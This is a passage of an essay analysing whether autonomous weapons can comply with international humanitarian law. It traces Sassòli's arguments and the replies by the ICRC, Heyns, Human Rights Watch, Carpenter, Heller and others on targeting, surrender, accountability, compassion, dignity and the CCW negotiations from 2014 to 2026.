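Amoroso argues for human involvement on practical grounds. The duty of precaution requires attackers to use any reasonably available means that would help them identify targets correctly, so the law requires human involvement if it makes targeting more accurate. He thinks it usually does, because AI systems make strange errors that people do not. An enemy can also deceive these systems by altering an image in ways a person would not notice. This is a good argument for keeping people involved with current machines. It is a weaker argument for a permanent rule, since it would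 no longer apply wherever tests showed that a human supervisor made the results worse.

### Calling off an attack

Sassòli found it especially hard to say what the duty to call off an unlawful attack requires of an autonomous weapon. In the ICRC summary, he answered that engineers must build the weapon to detect changes in its surroundings as well as a human would. If an ambulance pulls up beside a tank while a munition circles above, the munition must detect the ambulance and hold off.

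No one expects this of an artillery shell, which can't be recalled once fired. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while some loitering munitions stay up for hours. The more time passes between the human decision and the strike, the more likely it is that circumstances will have changed. Sassòli's demand is therefore reasonable for the weapons he had in mind, but would be excessive for a missile that reaches its target in seconds.

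One change a weapon must be able to detect is surrender. Wood emphasizes that the law protects an enemy who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and does not require attackers to guess at unexpressed intentions. He argues that machines can reliably recognize patterns such as dropped weapons and raised hands, and that some existing systems already do. Amoroso cites reports that the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry robot can recognize surrender, but cautions that it is stationed in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, where little could cause it to make a mistake.

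The ICRC is much more doubtful. It argues that a soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to raise one may look alike to a sensor, and that there is no agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. States could settle the flag's meaning by treaty, but that would not help the wounded who cannot signal.

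Good sensors would still not be enough. In the radar example, nothing near the target changed, so even a drone that detected its surroundings as well as any human would have attacked unless someone at headquarters told it to stop. This is a reason to prefer the approach of the ICRC and Amoroso, who want a human supervisor to be able to interrupt the weapon. The ICRC adds that a weapon nobody can supervise in this way must be able to destroy or disable itself, and must stop operating once it no longer serves the purpose the army launched it for.

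Human supervisors can also fail, and both Heyns and Amoroso warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong. Amoroso proposes training operators in what the system cannot do and designing displays that explain why it has chosen a target. He also accepts that operators of a missile-defense system such as Israel's Iron Dome do not have time to examine each decision in detail, and that the law does not require the impossible.

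### Programming in peacetime

IHL mostly governs conduct during armed conflict, but engineers may program a weapon years before a war begins. Suppose a programmer sets a weapon's threshold for recognizing a rifle so low that the weapon classifies a shovel as one. Four years later a war starts, and the weapon kills farmers carrying shovels. Did anyone violate IHL when the programmer chose the threshold?

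In the ICRC summary, Sassòli suggested that IHL should cover everything a state does with the aim of producing effects during an armed conflict. Even if it does not, he argued, a state that goes to war with a weapon it programmed badly in peacetime has failed, from the first day, to take all feasible precautions. This seems right, and it means the timing of the programming matters little for state responsibility. He admitted that criminal responsibility is trickier, because war crimes law punishes conduct connected with an armed conflict, and there was no conflict when the programmer set the threshold.

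The Article 36 review is the one duty that clearly applies in peacetime, and autonomy greatly expands it. Reviewers have traditionally asked whether a weapon is of a forbidden kind, such as a blinding laser. Amoroso explains that with an autonomous weapon they must also ask whether it can follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, because it carries out the targeting itself. He concludes that today's systems pass only under certain conditions. They may find targets on their own in places like deserts or the open sea, where civilians are absent or clearly separated from the targets. In a city, people would have to make the critical decisions during planning.

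Legal review is hardest to apply to weapons that keep learning. A state must review a weapon again after any change that affects how it works, and the ICRC includes changes that result from machine learning. If a weapon adjusted its targeting after every mission, lawyers would have to review it each time. An army could avoid this by freezing the software before deployment and reviewing each new version, but the weapon would then lose the ability to adapt in the field, which Sassòli envisaged in his definition of autonomy.

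### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Sassòli listed the accountability of those who produce and program autonomous weapons as one of the matters states must clarify. Like Sassòli, Heyns told the ICRC meeting that there is always a human somewhere in what he called the "wider loop". But his main point was that it is far from clear whether the people in that loop can be held legally responsible.

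Heyns was concerned with failures during normal, authorized use, not the easy case of someone who maliciously programs a machine to kill civilians. A commander accused of a war crime could reply that his superiors had approved the weapon and that he had relied on experts to assess its risks. Convicting him would normally require proof of intent or knowledge, and he may have had neither. Command responsibility does not clearly apply, because in its current form it concerns a commander's control over other people. Each programmer typically writes only one part of the software, perhaps without a weapon in mind. Manufacturers might face product liability or even corporate prosecution, but courts had hardly tested this. States are responsible for violations by their forces, but Heyns noted that they had rarely had to pay compensation for breaches of IHL. He feared that responsibility could be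 spread so widely that no one would be held responsible.

In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic published a report on this problem, "Mind the Gap". They argued that commanders and operators would usually escape criminal liability for killings they did not intend or foresee. Victims who sued for damages would also face serious obstacles, including the immunity that American law gives the military and its contractors. The two groups cited this as a reason for a ban.

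Wood thinks responsibility is easier to locate. If a weapon's behavior is predictable enough for its mission, the person who deployed it is responsible for any breach, and a bad outcome means that this person chose the wrong weapon. This reasoning works well for a commander who sends a machine that confuses shovels with rifles into a village at harvest time. But it works less well if a commander uses a tested machine within its limits and it shoots a group of surrendering soldiers for a reason nobody foresaw. The Rendulic Rule, which Wood relies on elsewhere, would protect this second commander because he acted reasonably on the information he had.

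Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that this already happens. When a bomb's guidance fails and it hits a hospital, there may be no criminal, and nobody concludes that guided bombs are unlawful. But a soldier who deliberately shot the surrendering men would face trial, whereas the same killings by a machine might count as an accident. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines could therefore commit fewer unlawful killings in total and still leave more of them unpunished. Sassòli gives most weight to the total. Heyns considers accountability part of the right to life, so for him a lower total would not be enough.

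Heyns did see one advantage in autonomous weapons, which is that they would record everything they did, so investigators would know far more about an attack than they usually learn from soldiers. These records would help establish what happened, but a court would still need a defendant. Heyns concluded that accountability follows control, and that states must ensure meaningful human control over each attack.

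Sassòli requires that people always be able to predict what the weapon will do. This would also narrow the gap, because a commander who can foresee an unlawful killing can be held responsible for it. A rule could put this into practice by requiring the manufacturer to state the conditions in which the weapon is reliable and the commander to stay within them. The commander would then be responsible for an unlawful killing outside those conditions. An unlawful killing within them would suggest that the manufacturer or the officials who approved the weapon were at fault, though convicting them would still require proof of what they knew.

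## How ban advocates replied, from 2014 to 2026

### The exchange in Geneva

Sassòli presented his case to the CCW on 14 May 2014, the second day of a four-day meeting attended by 86 governments. Two other lawyers, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Matthew Waxman, spoke on the same panel. Both thought existing law could govern autonomous weapons, and Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. Pakistan's delegation said the panelists all found the weapons not inherently illegal, but it called it "highly debatable" that the law for ordinary weapons should apply to a killing machine.

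According to Wareham's report of the talk, Sassòli told the delegates that autonomous weapons would be better able to evaluate both the risk to civilians and the military advantage. This went further than his March summary for the ICRC, in which he had singled out military advantage as something a machine could not evaluate unless people kept updating it. Wareham worked from campaigners' notes taken in the room, which may have missed a qualification.

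Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied the next morning that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. She called the weapons' inability to comply with existing law "a major problem" and said new law was the best solution. Sassòli, however, disputed that this inability would last.

Heather Roff spoke for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that Noel Sharkey chaired. She argued that autonomous systems cannot be effectively controlled because their behavior is probabilistic by definition and therefore unpredictable. She was challenging Sassòli's first premise, but her reasoning would also imply that gunners cannot control artillery fire. Gunners cannot predict exactly where a shell will land, but they control their fire by knowing how widely the shells scatter. Whether anyone can measure the variation in a machine's decisions is a harder question, because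 those decisions depend on what the machine encounters.

The ICRC observed that the lawyers' presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". This was fair, though Sassòli had labeled his assumptions as such. The ICRC also asked the panel whether "not inherently illegal" meant lawful in all circumstances or only in some, and how an army could test a weapon whose effects it could not predict. China's delegate asked how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not yet exist, which was as difficult a question for Docherty as for Sassòli.

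Five states called for a ban during the meeting: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. No government defended the weapons vigorously, although the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke of them as desirable.

Ban advocates also replied in writing. Human Rights Watch answered twelve claims by opponents of a ban in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), produced with Harvard's clinic for the May meeting, and expanded the list to sixteen in *Making the Case* (2016). Neither report names Sassòli. Both mostly quote Arkin, Schmitt and Thurnher, and Anderson and Waxman, so their rebuttals apply to him only where he agrees with those writers.

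### Machines that cannot refuse

Sassòli wrote that only human beings can deliberately break the rules they were instructed to follow. This is an advantage of machines when the instructions are lawful, but it also means that only a human being can refuse an unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, attended the May meeting and made this argument that week on the blog Duck of Minerva. She was responding to several speakers who had claimed that robots would never commit rape. Sassòli was one of them, according to Wareham, though Carpenter's post names Arkin instead. She pointed out that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines rape broadly enough to include forced penetration with any object, which a machine could carry out. More importantly, she thought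 the speakers were treating wartime rape as a crime of undisciplined individuals, when states have often ordered it. Japan enslaved Korean women for its soldiers during the Second World War, and in Bosnia men were told to rape or face castration and death.

Carpenter also cited data that Dara Cohen of Harvard had collected on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. State forces reportedly committed rape in 67 of them, or 78%. In 85% of those 67 wars, the reports included rape in detention.

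These figures refute the idea that lawless rebels commit most rape in war. They do not show how often anyone ordered it, because a guard who rapes a prisoner on his own initiative also counts as a state perpetrator. The evidence that rape was ordered comes from Carpenter's historical cases. Sassòli's point still holds where soldiers act without orders, since a machine would have no impulse to rape.

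Carpenter's broader criticism is that defenders of autonomous weapons compare the weapons with the average soldier "whose state wants her not to commit war crimes". This describes Sassòli's comparison well, and the comparison leaves out crimes that happen because soldiers obey unlawful orders, which a machine would obey even more readily. Belarus gave the CCW the example of a government that regards every adult in an enemy country as a potential soldier and could program its weapons to kill them all. Human Rights Watch added that even hardened troops sometimes turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have this worry.

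Defenders can answer that programming a machine to commit atrocities is already a crime, and that tyrants already commit them with the weapons they have. But a massacre by soldiers needs many people, any of whom may refuse or later testify, while one by machines might need only a few engineers and an officer.

The amount of protection lost would depend on how often soldiers refuse orders to commit atrocities, and neither Carpenter nor Human Rights Watch gives a figure. Without one, nobody can compare the atrocities that refusal prevents with the killings from fear and anger that machines would avoid. Carpenter's own cases are discouraging, because in them the soldiers obeyed. The objection is still a serious challenge to the hope that autonomous weapons would make war in general more lawful, but it is much weaker against Sassòli's narrower claim about an army that is trying to obey the law.

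Sandvik and Lohne (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, sided with Carpenter after debating an unnamed law professor who had promised war without rape. They object that such promises depend on the technology always working as intended. They also suspect that people selling weapons are exploiting the moral authority of the struggle against wartime rape. Some sellers may be doing so, but their motives don't affect whether the promise is sound.

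### Compassion

Sassòli listed the emotions that a robot would lack, including hatred and fear. Human Rights Watch conceded that this argument had some merit, but replied that robots would also lack compassion and the ordinary human reluctance to kill. It relied on research about soldiers who would not shoot. The best-known figure comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American general who interviewed soldiers during the Second World War and concluded that only 15 to 20% of them usually fired at the enemy. Historians have disputed that number since the 1980s. Some soldiers in the American Civil War also showed signs of reluctance, loading their rifles again and again without firing.

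Most of this research concerns reluctance to kill enemy combatants. Human Rights Watch says it is reasonable to assume that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians, the wounded and those who surrender. The assumption is generally plausible, but soldiers who have just lost friends may be much less reluctant to kill the people they hold responsible.

The law allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy, so a soldier who decides to let him sleep is being kinder than the law requires. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2014 that international law does not require such inhibitions, although the corresponding sentence in the 2016 version omits the remark. Compassion of this kind therefore does not show that soldiers obey the law better than machines would. But Sassòli's comparison leaves it out, and an army that replaced its soldiers with machines that followed the law perfectly might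 kill more people without breaking the law.

The fullest answer on Sassòli's side came in 2023, when Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, published *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, sets anger aside and does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. He maintains that compassion is irrelevant to complying with IHL, that stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad results.

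Heller uses Sassòli's 2014 article to answer a related claim by Human Rights Watch. The group had argued that telling a fighter from a civilian requires reading intentions from clues such as tone of voice and body language, which people can do because they identify with one another. In a passage Heller quotes, Sassòli replies that even a human soldier never knows another person's intent and need not inquire into it. The soldier has to go by "objective indications" of danger. Heller adds that in many cases a uniform is enough to identify a fighter, and a camera can recognize a uniform.

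This answer is convincing for uniformed armies, but less so where fighters dress as civilians, because body language may be one of the objective indications. A machine would have to be good at recognizing fear in someone's face, though it would not need to feel fear itself.

Heller's evidence about people is also stronger than his evidence about machines. To show that software can recognize clothing, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy, close to human performance. The photographs did not show people covered in mud or trying to deceive the camera, as combatants may be. Machine vision has improved since, but Heller's conclusion that it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with IHL better than soldiers is still a forecast. Soldiers' flaws make that standard easier to meet, but they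 are not evidence that any machine has met it.

### From possible to probable

Asaro's demand that defenders show a good outcome to be probable, not just possible, challenged everyone who hoped the weapons would save lives. At the ICRC meeting he listed what might go wrong, including military and political instability, unintended attacks and hacking. Given those risks, he argued, the weapons' proponents bore the burden of proof and should establish processes that would guarantee better protection for civilians. But a guarantee is much more than a probability, and no weapons policy, including a ban, could offer one.

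He also asked how anyone would measure the outcome. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth inadvertently showed how hard this is when he asked the experts at the same meeting how many civilians, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, CIA drones had killed in Pakistan in 2013. The options ran from zero to more than a thousand, and each got at least one vote. Only three people chose the bureau's range, zero to ten. If specialists differ this much about a weapon already in use, an army's claim that its new machines spare civilians will be hard to check.

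At the CCW, the United States argued from the other side, asking on what basis a weapon that can be used lawfully could be called illegal in itself, and who bears the burden of proof. Both sides can be right, because they are asking about different decisions. Anyone who says that existing law already forbids a weapon should have to show that it does, and anyone who wants governments to spend money building it to protect civilians should have to show that it will protect them. Sassòli's claim that compliance is possible answers those who say it is impossible, but it is not enough to justify building a weapon.

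Legal reviews are supposed to keep unlawful weapons out of arsenals. According to Human Rights Watch, fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process in 2016. It knew of no state that had disclosed a review rejecting a weapon, or that had stopped developing one because of a review. Secrecy may partly explain this, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the reviews work.

The most damaging precedent for Sassòli's interim advice is the cluster munition, which scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target alone in an empty desert, and Sassòli proposed limiting autonomous weapons, for the time being, to much the same kind of setting. Human Rights Watch points out that armies went on to use cluster munitions in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Heyns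 had a similar worry, because states had already used drones outside armed conflicts while claiming the wider freedom to kill that applies within them.

Naval missile-defense guns are a partial counterexample because they have stayed in their narrow role for decades, but a gun mounted on a ship is of little use for attacking a town. A loitering munition that can hunt tanks in a desert can also hunt vehicles in a suburb, unless the commander holds back or a software limit prevents it.

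Ban advocates also feared that the weapons would spread to armies less careful than the ones that developed them. By November 2016 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Heller wrote in 2023 that armed forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode to attack in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides in Ukraine had them. It was unclear whether anyone in Ukraine had switched the mode on, because a human normally supervised those drones. These cases support the prediction about proliferation but don't show whether civilians fared better.

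Human Rights Watch invokes the precautionary principle from environmental law to justify acting before the evidence is in. The principle holds that uncertainty is no reason to put off cheap measures against serious or irreversible harm. Human Rights Watch says a treaty would cost little, but it counts only the expense of negotiating and implementing one. If Sassòli is right, a ban would also cause irreversible harm, because civilians would die whom better weapons would have spared.

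Human Rights Watch has a better argument that this loss would be small. Remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger and leave a human to decide whether to fire. Their operators do not need to shoot first to save their own lives, so drones offer one of Sassòli's main advantages for robots without autonomy. Autonomous weapons would still have the advantages of speed, the ability to work when the enemy jams the link, and freedom from human indifference. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing an ant, which suggests that removing fear may also remove some compassion.

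Heller largely concedes the objection, which Heyns raised in 2013, that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. He thinks critics even understate the problem by counting only soldiers' lives, since a government may also be more willing to fight if it expects to kill fewer civilians. This is awkward for Sassòli, because the danger grows as the weapons get better at sparing civilians, as he hoped they would. But Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have also made it easier to go to war, so the objection applies to modern warfare in general.

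### Dignity

The remaining objection would hold even if every machine obeyed the law perfectly. Heyns told the ICRC meeting that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines threatens the dignity of anyone they target, including combatants whom a soldier could lawfully kill. Asaro added that people already care how and why someone died, as well as whether the killing was allowed. The same death may be a tragic accident or a war crime, depending on the attacker's intent. He compared killing by machine to slavery and torture, which harm their victims and lower the value a society places on human beings.

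Asaro also argued that only a rational or moral agent can decide whether taking a life is justified. In his view, an algorithm may establish that someone fits the definition of an enemy combatant, but it cannot judge whether that is a good enough reason to kill this person, or whether the army could reach its objective while sparing him. He concluded that any killing without meaningful human control is arbitrary, even if IHL permits it.

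In 2014 Human Rights Watch treated morality mainly as a reason to reject the weapons' supposed benefits. By 2016 it had given the subject its own section, which drew support from the Holy See and from Heyns, who had written that no level of technical competence could justify morally unacceptable weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or the meaning of its loss, letting it decide to kill conflicts with the principle of dignity in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

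Sassòli thought that most objections of principle fail when autonomous weapons are compared with other means of warfare, and Heller makes this comparison in detail. He argues that the machine decides nothing and only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so a person has decided to kill, though not exactly whom. That has long been true of other weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. The crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. The victim of a distant strike also could not tell whether a person or a program had selected the target, and Heller suspects that many people would prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to a slow one from a soldier's badly aimed bullet.

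This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts high-altitude bombing and rejects autonomous weapons only because they are impersonal. It works less well for a small drone that searches a trench and selects the people in it one by one, because a soldier in that trench, unlike a bomber's crew, could have looked at each man and let one go. Heller also compares autonomous weapons to American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behavior fits a pattern. Someone who values dignity may answer that those strikes are wrong too.

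Heller admits that nobody can refute the most uncompromising version of the dignity argument, because people either accept its premises or do not. He expects most people to side with the machine if it kills fewer innocents. Human Rights Watch cites polls that found opposition to the weapons in general. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 68% of those with an opinion opposed them, as did 56% of respondents in a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries. In the second survey, the most common main reason was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. These results do not show how many people would still object if they knew that the machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldier.

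Ban advocates want the law to reflect this public unease through the Martens Clause, noting that revulsion helped bring about the ban on blinding lasers. The United States told the CCW in 2014 that the clause does not by itself prohibit any weapon, and that the law would otherwise have to change whenever public opinion did. This objection is a reason for courts to be careful with polls, but governments can still write a moral judgment into a new treaty, as they did with blinding lasers.

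### The talks after 2014

Five states called for a preemptive ban in May 2014. By November 2016 fourteen did, most of them without large arms industries. Heller counts at least seventy states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, that had responded to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by 2022. This count overstates the agreement, since it refers to a joint statement at the UN and Heller himself notes that those states disagree about what meaningful human control requires.

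The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol. Wareham noted that a single government could also have kept the subject off the agenda in 2013. The consensus rule is an obstacle for both ban advocates and Sassòli, whose proposal requires states to agree on how to compare a machine with a soldier and on who is responsible for the people who program it.
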